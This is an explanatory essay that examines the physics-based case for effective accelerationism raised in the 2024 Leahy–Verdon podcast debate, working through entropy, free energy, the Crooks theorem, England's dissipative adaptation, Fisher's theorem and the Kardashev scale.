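# Thermodynamic and free-energy arguments for acceleration in the Leahy–Verdon debate

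## The debate and the physics terms it used

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants faster technological and economic growth, led by artificial intelligence. Part of its case comes from thermodynamics, the physics of heat, work and disorder. Its supporters argue that physical law favours civilisations that grow and consume more energy, so people ought to help them grow. Guillaume Verdon, who co-founded the movement, and Connor Leahy, who warns that AI could end in catastrophe, debated this claim at length on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). The audio version came out on 3 February 2024 and lasts about three hours. By one viewer's account, the moderator hardly intervened, and Verdon's positions got most of the scrutiny for the first two hours.

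### The two speakers

Leahy was then chief executive of Conjecture, an AI safety company he had founded. He had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds and releases open language models. He came to the debate arguing for regulation. The topic list for a companion episode from the same day, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Connor Leahy*, includes the need for competent and incorruptible institutions to handle risky technology. According to one viewer's notes, he told Verdon near the end that a society which keeps rolling dice with no plan to stop will eventually roll its own death. He has since gone further. He stopped leading Conjecture in 2026, and in a later interview, Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he speaks as US director of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI more capable than people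 at practically everything). He argues there that companies are building systems that nobody knows how to control and that, by the companies' own account, may surpass humans. The podcast's description presents an outright ban as perhaps the safest path.

Verdon trained as a theoretical physicist and worked on quantum computing at Google before he founded Extropic in 2022. According to Extropic (2023), which announced $14.1 million in seed funding on 4 December 2023, the company is building computers that use physical noise instead of suppressing it. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) still listed it among the start-ups looking for an alternative to conventional AI hardware. Verdon wrote online as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes revealed his name in December 2023, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. He set out what he wanted for AI in a live audio discussion on X on 4 February 2024, the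 day after the podcast appeared. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), a machine transcript of that session, he asks for open-source models and ubiquitous access to computing power, and he rejects any registration of chips or government back doors in hardware. He fears tyranny, because states and a few large firms could use strong AI to steer everyone else if only they had it. He also expects the market to eliminate dangerous systems, since customers would not pay for them and companies would not give them chips to run on. He said some regulation from the top could be useful, so long as it was "super light touch".

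### Where the argument lies in the recording

Machine Learning Street Talk published a chapter list with the podcast, and four of the chapters are relevant to the physics argument. The video has the same chapters, but each starts five minutes and nine seconds later, according to the timestamps in its description.

| Chapter | Podcast version | Start in the video | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| False vacuum collapse | 28:57 to 34:56 | 34:06 | 6 min |
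| Optimising for growth versus value | 39:26 to 52:38 | 44:35 | 13 min |
| Is versus ought | 52:38 to 1:02:29 | 57:47 | 10 min |
| Morality and value | 1:28:49 to 1:43:34 | 1:33:58 | 15 min |

That comes to about 44 minutes, roughly a quarter of the debate, and these chapters are not all about thermodynamics. Neither entropy nor energy appears in any of the titles, although entropy is among the themes listed in the programme's description. The first of the four chapters concerns a hypothetical device that would tip empty space into a lower-energy state and destroy everything, and the third concerns whether facts alone can tell anyone what to do. The debate's longest chapter, at 36 minutes, is about institutions and regulation. The companion episode from Machine Learning Street Talk is a better source for Leahy's own thoughts on the physics. It has a ten-minute chapter on entropy, life and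 morality, and its topic list attributes to him the view that life is a process that "rides entropy". The hosts add there that they consider both men's views "quite extreme".

The recording is the only definitive source for who said what. The chapter list gives only the order of topics. The video's description by Machine Learning Street Talk also links to a map of the debate made with the Society Library, a nonprofit that charts the arguments in public disputes. Some viewers published notes, one set with timestamps throughout. These notes are paraphrases, and their writers had sympathies. One viewer thought Leahy's questions were unfair, while another thought Verdon kept switching between modest claims and much stronger ones.

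### Entropy and the second law

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we observe of a system. Someone who looks at a battery on a table can find out its charge, its size and its temperature. Where each molecule sits and how fast it moves remains unknown, and an enormous number of molecular arrangements would look exactly the same from outside. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula turns that number, Ω, into an entropy S:

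S = k ln Ω

Here ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin (J/K). The logarithm is convenient because when two independent systems are combined, their numbers of arrangements multiply, but their entropies add.

The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else, does not fall on average. This is largely because molecules move at random from one arrangement to another, so they end up in the kind of state that has the most arrangements. The law holds only on average because a handful of molecules can, by chance, briefly drift towards a state with fewer arrangements. In something the size of a battery, this is so unlikely that nobody will ever see it happen.

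When heat Q flows into surroundings at absolute temperature T, their entropy rises by Q/T. The same amount of heat therefore adds more entropy to cold surroundings than to hot ones.

### Free energy and dissipation

Nobody can destroy energy, so when people speak of using it up they must mean the loss of something else, and that something is free energy: the part of a system's energy that can do work at a given temperature. The Helmholtz free energy is

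F = U − TS

where U is the system's total energy. (Chemists, who mostly work at constant pressure, prefer a close relative called the Gibbs free energy. The difference does not matter here.)

The formula follows from the second law in a few lines. Suppose a system has the same temperature T as its surroundings and undergoes some change, in which its energy changes by ΔU and its entropy by ΔS. Along the way it does work W and gives off heat Q. Conservation of energy requires W + Q = −ΔU. The surroundings gain entropy Q/T, so the total entropy that the process creates is

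σ = ΔS + Q/T

and the second law requires that σ be zero or more. Solving the first equation for Q and putting it into the second gives

W = −ΔF − Tσ

The fall in free energy is thus the most work anyone can extract. If they extract less, the difference equals T times the entropy production. Physicists call this lost work dissipation.

Take a battery that holds one kilowatt-hour, which is 3.6 million joules (3.6 MJ), in a room at 300 K, or about 27 °C. Connect it to an ideal motor and all 3.6 MJ can become work, enough to lift a one-tonne car some 367 metres. No entropy appears, and the free energy has merely moved from the battery to the raised car. A real motor of 80 per cent efficiency would turn 0.72 MJ into heat and produce 2,400 J/K of entropy. Now short-circuit the battery instead. It does no work at all, the whole 3.6 MJ becomes heat, and the entropy produced is

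3,600,000 J ÷ 300 K = 12,000 J/K

All the energy remains in the slightly warmer air and walls, but it can no longer be used to lift anything. In Boltzmann's terms, the number of possible arrangements of the room and battery together has grown by a factor of e raised to about 9 × 10²⁶, which is why the warm room does not recharge the battery.

The example also distinguishes capturing free energy from dissipating it, which people tend to conflate when they talk about "using energy". Charging a battery captures and stores free energy, while short-circuiting the battery dissipates it. A civilisation does both, and claiming that physics favours capture is different from claiming that it favours dissipation.

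"Free energy" also has a second meaning. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's "free energy principle" holds that living things minimise free energy, and a laboratory blog at Washington State University (2018) discusses it alongside the thermodynamic kind. Friston's quantity, variational free energy, is a statistical upper bound on how surprising an agent's observations are, not a store of energy. The blog loosely describes it as the gap between expectations and sensory input.

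### How living things stay ordered

A living body stays highly ordered for decades without violating the second law of thermodynamics. The law rules out a decrease in entropy only for isolated systems, and a body is not isolated.

The same battery could run a refrigerator that moves 10.8 MJ of heat out of a cabinet at 275 K, which lowers the cabinet's entropy by about 39,300 J/K. The refrigerator releases that heat, plus the 3.6 MJ from the battery, into a kitchen at 300 K. This 14.4 MJ raises the kitchen's entropy by 48,000 J/K, so total entropy rises by about 8,700 J/K even though the cabinet's entropy falls.

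An organism does something similar through chemistry. An adult human takes in roughly 8 to 10 MJ of food energy a day, equivalent to between two and three of these batteries. The body uses it to build proteins, pump ions and replace worn-out cells, and nearly all of it leaves as heat. This maintains the body's internal order while increasing the entropy of its surroundings. Without food and air, the body loses that order.

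The second law therefore permits life, but this does not mean that it requires life or favours a world with more of it. A stone sitting still at room temperature does not violate the law, and the derivation above does not determine how fast free energy must decrease or by what route. An argument that physics favours growth needs a stronger principle than the second law, and Verdon believes one exists.

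### The argument in three steps

In the transcript from AlphaGrowth, Verdon says he wrote the argument down as notes to himself on how he might view civilisation much as he viewed a computer. He was founding Extropic around that time and was already thinking about thermodynamics. A co-author using the name bayeslord joined him, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* appeared on 10 July 2022. In it, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) promise "a physics-first view" of the movement. They present their claims as a list of bullet points, which they say came together quickly, and leave readers to work out some of the connections.

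*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also argues against regulation, using a separate premise from the biologist Ronald Fisher. As the manifesto states Fisher's theorem, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. The manifesto concludes that varied, competing markets will adapt better than anything under central control. A reader could accept this argument and reject the thermodynamic one, or the reverse.

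1. **Physics favours matter that captures and dissipates more free energy.** The manifesto rests this on the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis of "dissipative adaptation" and on the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which relates the probability of a process to the entropy it produces. Its wording is strong: the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted itself to capture more free energy and turn it into more entropy.

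2. **Growing, more intelligent civilisations are such matter.** Replication multiplies the things that consume free energy, so the manifesto treats evolution as a special case of the first step. Intelligence enters as a faster form of the same adaptation, because it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources. Companies and states are then "meta-organisms" that compete for those resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs energy towards the upkeep and growth of civilisation. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the same idea, likewise describes a principle that is supposed to favour countries and markets as well as living things.

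3. **So we should speed their growth.** In the manifesto's phrase, e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", and one of its goals is to help the adaptive process accelerate "rather than attempt to decelerate it". The first two steps are claims about what happens. Only here does the word "should" come in.

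## What the physics of dissipation says about life and growth

The first two steps depend on the claim of an exponential bias. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by Jezos and bayeslord, bases this claim on the Crooks theorem. Verdon repeated it to the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023, saying that configurations of matter "better at acquiring free energy and dissipating more heat are exponentially more likely" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). His example was that a human being produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass, so life suits a universe that "wants to produce more entropy". He concluded that, by the laws of physics, the future will be "better and grander statistically".

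The theorem is sound, and experiments have confirmed it. The trouble lies in what Verdon takes it to compare.

### What the Crooks theorem compares

The physicist Gavin Crooks derived the theorem in 1999. To see what it covers, take a strand of RNA that has folded back on itself like a hairpin, in water at temperature T. Pull its ends apart on a fixed schedule and measure the work W this takes. Water molecules jostle the strand, so W varies from one pull to the next. Then start with open strands and run the schedule backwards, so that they refold. After many runs in each direction, the results obey

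P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF)/kT]

Here P_F(W) is the probability that a forward pull takes work W, and P_R(−W) is the probability that a refolding strand gives the same amount back. ΔF is the free-energy difference between the open and the folded strand, and k is Boltzmann's constant. W is now the work done *on* the system, the opposite of the convention used for the battery, so W − ΔF is the dissipation, Tσ, and the right-hand side is exp(σ/k). The relation is exact no matter how violently one pulls, as long as each run starts from equilibrium. Experiments with RNA confirmed it in 2005.

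The exponential therefore measures how much more likely a process is than its reverse, not how often the process happens. For example, suppose a molecule can change by either of two routes. Route A dissipates 5 kT and Route B dissipates 20 kT, but Route B has a high energy barrier, so the molecule rarely takes it.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Dissipation | 5 kT | 20 kT |
| How often it happens | once a second | once in a million seconds (11.6 days) |
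| Forward rate divided by reverse rate | e⁵, about 148 | e²⁰, about 485 million |
| Typical wait before it reverses | 2.5 minutes | 15 million years |

B is far harder to undo, yet A happens a million times as often. In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, the physicists Baiesi and Maes (2017) explain how this is possible. They write the forward rate of any such step as ψ·exp(σ/2k) and the reverse rate as ψ·exp(−σ/2k), where ψ describes how accessible the route is. The ratio of the two rates is exp(σ/k), which doesn't depend on ψ. The theorem therefore places no restriction on ψ, and in this example ψ is the reason A happens more often.

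Verdon has a good reply, which is that the molecule will reach B's end state if we wait longer. Each time it takes route A, it comes back after about two and a half minutes and gets another chance at B. It needs about a million such rounds, or just under five years, before it takes B, and then it stays there for about 15 million years. Over a very long time it spends about 3.3 million times as long in B's end state as in A's. The exponential claim is therefore right that irreversible steps accumulate. But the reply works only if the molecule has years to spare and no third reaction leads out of B. It also doesn't show that dissipation continues, because the 20 kT is released only once and a molecule that sits in B's end state may give off no more heat.

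### Dissipative adaptation

England's hypothesis goes beyond the Crooks theorem because it does compare different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, took the Crooks relation for one outcome and divided it by the same relation for another. England developed the idea in 2015 under the name "dissipative adaptation". Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, give the result in this form, with slightly different symbols:

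P(x→y) / P(x→z) = exp[−(E_y − E_z)/kT] × (R_y / R_z) × (⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩_z / ⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩_y)

The system starts in arrangement x, and y and z are two arrangements it might end up in. An outside drive, such as light or shaking, does work W on the system as it changes, and the angle brackets denote an average over many runs.

- The first factor concerns energy. An outcome with lower energy E is likelier, as it would be without any drive.
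- The second concerns access. R_y is the chance of getting from y back to x in the same time with the drive running backwards. A low barrier speeds up traffic in both directions, so an outcome that is easy to leave in this way is also easy to reach.
- The third concerns work. An outcome is likelier if the paths to it reliably absorb a lot of work from the drive.

Assume that all the states have equal energy and that the dissipated energy came from the drive. The work factor then favours route B by 3.3 million to one, but the access factor favours route A by 3.3 trillion to one, so route A is still favoured overall by a million to one.

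England gets a general tendency from the formula by assuming that the first two factors are equal across outcomes. He argued that many particles can form so many arrangements that a great number of outcomes should have the same energy and be equally easy to reach, and the work factor would then determine which are more likely. In 2015 he called this assumption a speculative hypothesis that researchers would have to test in particular systems. Even if it holds, releasing a lot of heat on average is not enough to favor an outcome, because large fluctuations in that heat count against it in the analysis by Perunov and colleagues.

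Energy from the drive lifts matter over a barrier that it would rarely cross through thermal motion alone. If the energy then leaks away as heat, it can't lift the matter back. As these changes accumulate, the structure comes to reflect the drive that shaped it. England pointed to an experiment with 40 conducting beads in oil under a high voltage. The beads tended to gather into branching structures that dissipated energy faster than the random arrangement they started from.

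He also warned that a structure that absorbed a lot of work in the past need not be good at absorbing it now. A loud note can make a goblet ring until it shatters, for example, and the broken glass no longer absorbs the sound as well. This warning matters a great deal for e/acc, because Jezos and bayeslord describe only matter that has adapted itself to capture more free energy.

### Simulations and robots

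Kachman and colleagues produced both outcomes in one simulation. Twenty particles moved along a line through a viscous fluid, forming and breaking springs with one another at random, while an outside force shook one of them at a steady frequency. The particles could be connected in roughly 10³⁹ ways. The researchers first made stretched springs less likely to break, and the particles settled into networks that resonated with the shaking and absorbed more power than random networks do. Steps towards higher absorption also tended to dissipate more work and be harder to reverse, as the hypothesis requires.

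Kachman and colleagues then changed the rule so that stretched springs snapped more readily, which is closer to how chemical bonds behave under strain. The resonant patterns largely disappeared, and the shaken network now absorbed less power than a random one. They count this as dissipative adaptation too, because the network had absorbed a lot of work before it shattered. That is reasonable, but it means the hypothesis alone does not predict that matter will come to dissipate more; in this case, that depended on how the springs broke.

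In *Spontaneous Fine-Tuning to Environment* (2017), Horowitz and England simulated a randomly connected chemical network whose surroundings pushed strongly on the chemistry only at certain rare combinations of concentrations. Over long runs, the network tended towards finely tuned states in which that push was extreme. Quanta Magazine reported on the first tests of England's hypothesis under the encouraging headline *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017). The journalist Natalie Wolchover was more guarded in a Wired article quoted by MIT News, writing that both simulations "appear to back" the thesis but that the implications for real life "remain speculative".

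Later theoretical work also describes both energy-seeking and energy-avoiding behaviour. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) describes a simple quantum system in which the most adapted state is the one reached by absorbing the most work. Its sequel includes both tendencies in its title, *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022).

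In 2021 Pavel Chvykov, Thomas Berrueta and colleagues, including England, published experiments in Science with small robots that flap their arms and push one another around inside a ring. The swarm spent most of its time in orderly "dances", which the researchers could predict from a quantity they called rattling. Rattling measures how strongly and how randomly the drive jostles an arrangement, and the swarm favoured arrangements where it was low. This principle is different from "more dissipation is likelier" and more successful.

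### The cost of making a copy

The manifesto's next link is replication. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, had already worked out a minimum price for a copy. Let g be the rate at which each replicator copies itself and δ the rate at which a new copy falls back into the ingredients it came from. In a short time dt, the chance of a copying event is g dt and the chance of its reversal is δ dt, so copying is g/δ times as likely as its reverse. A version of the Crooks relation for large groups of microscopic states then sets a lower limit on the entropy that one copying event must produce:

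σ ≥ k ln(g/δ)

England applied this to an RNA molecule that doubles its numbers in an hour. An RNA bond lasts about four years in water, so the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole to copy the molecule at that rate. It actually releases about 10. A DNA bond lasts 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16. That is more than the reaction can supply, so DNA could not copy itself this way at the same speed.

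For the bacterium *E. coli*, he estimated the chance that a new cell would fall apart within one 20-minute division. He assumed that the cell has 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together, and that each lasts about 600 years. The resulting minimum heat output is about 42 kT per bond. The bacterium gives off 220 kT per bond, less than six times as much.

This bound is the best support for e/acc. It can be rearranged as g ≤ δ·exp(σ/k), so the maximum growth rate rises exponentially with entropy production. England concluded that, other things being equal, a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. But the bound only limits growth and does not predict it. He wrote that, as far as thermodynamics is concerned, *E. coli* might grow dramatically faster while producing the same heat. The speed of particular reactions probably limits its growth.

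The bound also restricts only the ratio of g to δ. A replicator with g = 2 and δ = 0.02 per hour must produce at least k ln 100 of entropy per copy, and it grows at a net rate of 1.98 per hour. If both rates are ten times as high, the minimum stays the same but net growth rises to 19.8 per hour. A less durable replicator can therefore win without dissipating more per copy, and England listed this as one route to success in competition.

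*Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives England's relation from different assumptions about the underlying motion and describes his principles as credible. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general framework but disputes its application to living things, arguing that g and δ cannot both be constant rates per replicator if decay is the exact reverse of copying. In the simplest case, a molecule X turns an ingredient A into a second X. The reverse reaction needs two copies of X to meet, so its rate grows with the square of the population. Exponential growth with a steady death rate is possible only if the replicators decay into something other than their original ingredients, and then copying and decay are separate processes with no general law connecting them.

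Kolchinsky also recalculated the figures. *E. coli* cells die at a rate of about one in 2,000 per generation, without dissolving back into broth. At that rate, a bacterium must produce at least 7.6 k of entropy. It produces about 330 billion k, more than 40 billion times the minimum, so the limit places no practical constraint on it. For RNA, the true reverse of copying can take as little as a minute per nucleotide when one of the by-products is plentiful. England had instead used the four years that a bond survives in plain water.

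Replicators still need free energy. A population that runs out of it stops growing, and one that finds a new supply can outgrow its rivals. But the benefit of extra energy depends on how a replicator uses it. Baiesi and Maes tested the idea that more dissipation improves life's machinery, and found counterexamples. One was a model of kinesin, a motor protein that hauls cargo through cells and runs on the fuel molecule ATP. As they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimoles per litre, the rate of dissipation kept rising, but the motor's efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimoles per litre and then fell. In a second model, a biological clock also ticked most regularly at an intermediate rate of dissipation. A third model, of how senses adapt to a steady stimulus, also did not show that more dissipation is generally better.

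England himself does not expect physics to explain life completely. In Nautilus' *Why Physics Can’t Tell Us What Life Is*, he argues that first principles cannot explain life's origin.

### From cells to companies

The manifesto then extends its argument from evolution to intelligence, and then to companies, states and capitalism, without adding any physics. Jezos and bayeslord add that consciousness appears once intelligence reaches a sufficient scale. They say nobody need worry about unconscious "zombie" superintelligences, because these would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. They give no calculation for this, and it is hard to see what one would look like, since none of the equations above includes consciousness.

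Differences in the exponent also stop mattering in practice at large scales. For single molecules, the difference between e⁵ and e²⁰ is the difference between minutes and millions of years. But an hour of sunshine on a square metre of bare soil produces enough entropy to make the exponent around 10²⁶, and the exponent for an hour in a factory is also vast. Neither process will ever run in reverse, so the Crooks theorem gives no practical reason to expect the factory rather than the soil.

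The formula for comparing futures does not help here either, because nobody knows the access factor for a society. Perunov and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty even for ordinary matter. Using their relation in full would require the rates of all possible transitions, and anyone who had to find those might as well simulate the whole system in microscopic detail. Verdon's comparison of a person with a rock has a similar weakness. A person gives off more heat than a rock, but a bonfire of the same mass gives off more than either, so heat output alone does not show what will dominate the future.

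Competition better explains why companies that find energy and use it well tend to spread. This explanation is Darwinian and does not depend on Crooks's theorem.

### Fisher's theorem and free markets

Jezos and bayeslord do have a Darwinian argument, based on Fisher's theorem, and its mathematics is simple. Suppose that firms of type i hold a share pᵢ of the market and grow at a fixed rate rᵢ. The average growth rate is r̄ = Σ pᵢrᵢ. Types that grow faster than average gain share at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), so the average itself changes at the rate

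dr̄/dt = Σ pᵢrᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = variance of r

If half the market grows at 2 per cent a year and half at 6, the average is 4 per cent and initially rises by 0.04 percentage points a year. With rates of 0 and 8 per cent, the average is the same but rises four times as fast. As the faster-growing firms take over, the variance shrinks and the average stops rising unless someone introduces something new. To that extent the manifesto is right that a population without variation cannot adapt by selection.

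This doesn't mean that more variance is always better. Adding badly run firms raises the variance and makes the average improve faster, but only because they lowered the average first. Fisher's theorem is also narrower than the manifesto's version. It covers only the variation that parents pass on to offspring through their genes, and only the change that selection causes while the environment stays the same. Firms, by contrast, copy one another imperfectly, and their success changes the market for everyone else.

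Fisher's theorem also does not distinguish between regulation and free markets. Regulation may reduce variation by banning a technology or increase it by breaking up a monopoly. The manifesto's stronger points against central control are that regulators see only part of a chaotic system and rely on crude models of it, and that corruption at the top affects everything below. These are serious economic and political arguments, and they do not depend on the theorem.

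"Fitness" in the formula means only growth, so a firm that expands by dumping waste in a river counts as fit. The derivation also treats each firm's growth rate as independent of what the others do, so it leaves out the case that most concerns Leahy, in which one developer's mistake ruins everybody.

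## Which quantity is to be increased: entropy, free energy, growth or persistence

Anyone who wants civilisation to grow faster needs a measure of growth, and Verdon has named several. In a live discussion in March 2023, another speaker summed up e/acc as more material progress, technology and economic growth. Verdon replied "Nailed it", according to diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). That December, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called life "more optimal at producing entropy" and compared it to a fire that seeks out free energy. The day after the debate with Leahy came out, he spoke of progress in the "scope and scale of civilization", in AlphaGrowth's transcript. By 2026 he was saying he wanted civilisation to last as long as possible.

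These quantities can rise together for a while, but they are different, and some of them call for opposite actions.

| Quantity | What someone who maximised it would do | Where it conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | Burn every store of free energy eventually, by any means | Free energy held |
| Rate of dissipation | Burn it as fast as possible and prefer wasteful machines | Free energy held; persistence |
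| Free energy held | Store fuel and use as little as possible | Every measure of use |
| Free energy captured and used | Collect more energy and run more things on it | Free energy held, if the source is a finite stock |
| Position on the Kardashev scale | Command more power, for however short a time | Persistence |
| Economic growth | Produce more of what people pay for | The energy measures, if output grows while energy use falls |
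| Persistence | Avoid ruin, even if that means growing more slowly | Every measure of speed |

### Capturing, holding and burning

Suppose a civilisation captures free energy at a rate C and dissipates it at a rate D. Its stock F then changes at the rate

dF/dt = C − D

If a system captures 20 units of free energy a year and burns 15, its stock grows by 5. With the same capture, it can add more to the stock only by burning less. The slogan "maximise free energy" is therefore ambiguous. Taken literally, it means holding as much free energy as possible, like a battery that is never discharged. Someone with that goal would leave all coal in the ground and would put out the stars if they could, because stars radiate free energy away.

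Verdon clearly means something closer to C, the rate of capture. But fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so humanity's rising energy use has come mostly from running down a stock. If buried coal counts as part of what humanity holds, F has fallen throughout industrial growth.

### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 that civilisations could be ranked by the power they command. In Carl Sagan's later version, a civilisation that uses P watts has the rank

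K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Type I corresponds to 10¹⁶ W, Type II to 10²⁶ W (about a quarter of the Sun's output), and Type III to 10³⁶ W (roughly the scale of a galaxy). Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ W, which puts it at 0.73 on this scale. Each doubling of power adds 0.03, regardless of the starting level.

Using a logarithmic scale changes which risks are acceptable. If a technology had a 51 per cent chance of doubling civilisation's power and a 49 per cent chance of ending it, the expected number of watts would rise by 2 per cent, so someone who maximised expected watts would accept the gamble. They would keep accepting such gambles, and after ten of them civilisation would have about one chance in 840 of still existing. Someone who maximised expected K would refuse the first gamble, because zero watts is minus infinity on the logarithmic scale and no possible gain can offset that. Verdon describes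 the scale as logarithmic, so if he takes it as a literal guide to risky choices, he ought to be extremely cautious about extinction.

The scale also does not measure how long a civilisation lasts. A civilisation that runs on 2 × 10¹⁷ W for a thousand years ranks higher, at 1.13, than one that runs on 2 × 10¹³ W for a million years. It also uses ten times as much energy in total, but lasts only a thousandth as long.

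### Two uses of false vacuum collapse

Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its lowest-energy state. If it is not, some region could drop to a lower one. The change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Leahy used this idea twice in the debate, for different purposes. He first used it in the chapter that begins at 28:57 in Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast version, after a long exchange about whether any technology should be banned. By one viewer's account, the question was what people should do if someone had a device that could start a collapse, and whether they should hide it. Another viewer recognised a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing marbles from an urn that may contain a black one, meaning a technology that destroys the civilisation that finds it. This use is an objection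 about risk, and it applies to any goal that requires somebody to be alive. Verdon answered with a hypothetical about dangerous aliens.

The second use concerned e/acc's goal. The first viewer places the exchange at about 1:33, around the chapter on morality and value. In that viewer's rough paraphrase, Leahy remarked that e/acc turned out not to be about maximising entropy, Verdon said that it was about maximising free energy, and Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the false vacuum.

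That viewer called the question bad faith. He complained that Leahy's method was to get his opponent to state a goal and then take the wording to an extreme, which anyone can do to any goal. By the same method, someone who wants to stop AI progress could be told that they should want human extinction, since that would stop it too. A defender of Leahy replied that people want to stop AI for the sake of something else, so they have a reason not to go that far, whereas Verdon had offered growth as the definition of good.

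A second defender argued from the physics that the question was fair. Listeners normally allow for sensible exceptions when people say they value something, but Verdon had based his view on the Crooks theorem, whose exponent contains the entropy produced, with no correction for such exceptions. A collapse looks as though it would dissipate an enormous amount of free energy. When another commenter objected that maximising free energy is the opposite of what thermodynamics does, the same defender agreed that Verdon had been imprecise and should have said "the rate of free energy dissipation". Someone else pointed out that free energy is energy available for work, and asked how anyone could harness what a collapse releases.

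The answer to that last question largely settles the matter. If the goal is dissipation, Leahy's example is a serious problem, although the physics is less simple than the defender assumed. In the simplest models, nearly all the released energy goes into the motion of the expanding boundary, which leaves empty space behind it, so how much becomes heat depends on what the boundary hits. If the goal is free energy that a civilisation captures and uses, a collapse is the worst possible outcome, because it leaves nobody to capture anything. The question was therefore a fair request for a definition, but a poor description of the view Verdon has since spelled out. According to a third viewer, Verdon also conceded during the debate that he valued other things besides free energy and growth for their own sake.

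### A test with sunlight

One can test the entropy versions without any exotic physics. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W of sunlight, which comes from a surface at about 5,800 K, and radiates the same power back into space at an effective temperature of about 255 K. Treating both flows as simple heat, the planet produces entropy at a rate of roughly

1.2 × 10¹⁷ × (1/255 − 1/5,800) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁴ W/K

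The 2 × 10¹³ W that humanity uses also ends up as heat that leaves Earth at 255 K, which adds about 8 × 10¹⁰ W/K, or about 0.02 per cent, to the planet's entropy production. The true increase is slightly smaller, because the energy taken from sun, wind and rivers would have turned into heat anyway.

Black paint could dissipate more energy than civilisation does. Suppose that desert ground receives an average of 250 W of sunlight per square metre, and that paint cuts the share it reflects from 35 to 5 per cent. Each painted square metre then absorbs another 75 W. Ignoring light that the air would have absorbed on its way out, painting about 270,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of New Zealand, would match humanity's energy use. If Earth as a whole reflected 29 per cent of its sunlight instead of 30, the extra energy absorbed would be more than 80 times humanity's energy use. Life darkens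 some land, but a sterile ocean would be darker than most forests.

Verdon could reply that civilisation is young. If its energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, then in about 440 years it would be using energy as fast as Earth absorbs it from sunlight. But if that energy came from fusion or another new source on Earth, the waste heat would warm the planet by roughly 50 °C, so growth on this scale has to move into space. Even there, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, taking in light at 5,800 K and giving off heat at perhaps 300 K, would produce only as much entropy as a shell of ordinary dust at the same temperature.

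He could also compare dissipation per kilogram, as he did with the human and the rock. A person gives off about 1.4 W per kilogram and the Sun about 0.0002 W. But this is yet another quantity, and a fire still gives off more per kilogram than a person does.

The test therefore counts against total entropy and the rate of dissipation as measures of how well a civilisation is doing. It does not count against captured free energy, the Kardashev scale, economic growth or persistence, since black paint runs no machines and maintains nothing. Verdon can avoid the objection by choosing one of these four quantities, but the exponent in the Crooks theorem contains dissipation and none of them, so he would need a different reason to think that physics favours his choice.

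### Verdon's definition in 2026

In 2026 Verdon gave a fuller account to the physicist Steve Hsu in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, which includes a chapter of about 23 minutes on the "EAC Physics Framework". Verdon calls free energy capture "a much better metric for the progress of civilization" than pleasure. For a civilisation, he equates this metric with the Kardashev scale, which he describes as measuring the free energy that people capture and use for sustenance and growth. Hsu asked whether e/acc wanted something like a future in which humans had captured half the Sun's output, and Verdon agreed. Such a civilisation would rank at about 2.03 on the Kardashev scale.

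The words "for sustenance and growth" exclude black paint and false vacuum collapse. But a joule that heats a hospital is physically the same as one that heats an empty warehouse, so someone has to decide which uses count, and this makes the metric less objective than Verdon suggests.

Capture is also only the measure. He told Hsu that the aim is to maximise the "coherence time of civilization", a phrase borrowed from quantum physics, where coherence time is how long a system keeps its state before noise scrambles it. He regards pleasure and pain as biased, noisy signals of this coherence time, since pain usually warns of danger to survival. The 2022 manifesto had already treated energy as a means. In a passage quoted in *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, it told readers to seek energy beyond the solar system to maintain life and intelligence, because "most free energy lies outwards".

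Persistence is the most attractive candidate and the one Leahy could most easily accept, but persistence alone would favour a rock over a person. Verdon therefore also considers how much energy a form of life uses to maintain itself, along with how long it lasts. He gives no rule for weighing one against the other, and without one, nobody can rank the civilisation that lasted a thousand years against the one that lasted a million.

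How long a civilisation persists also depends on what counts as the same civilisation. Verdon told Hsu that a species which stays the same becomes unfit and dies out, while one that changes fast loses "mutual information" with its starting point, meaning that the later form carries less and less information about the earlier one. He expects some humans to alter their genes, some to merge with machines, and some machines to have no tie to humans. If those machines count as the same civilisation, its coherence time could be very long even if every human died, but if they don't, rapid change could shorten it.

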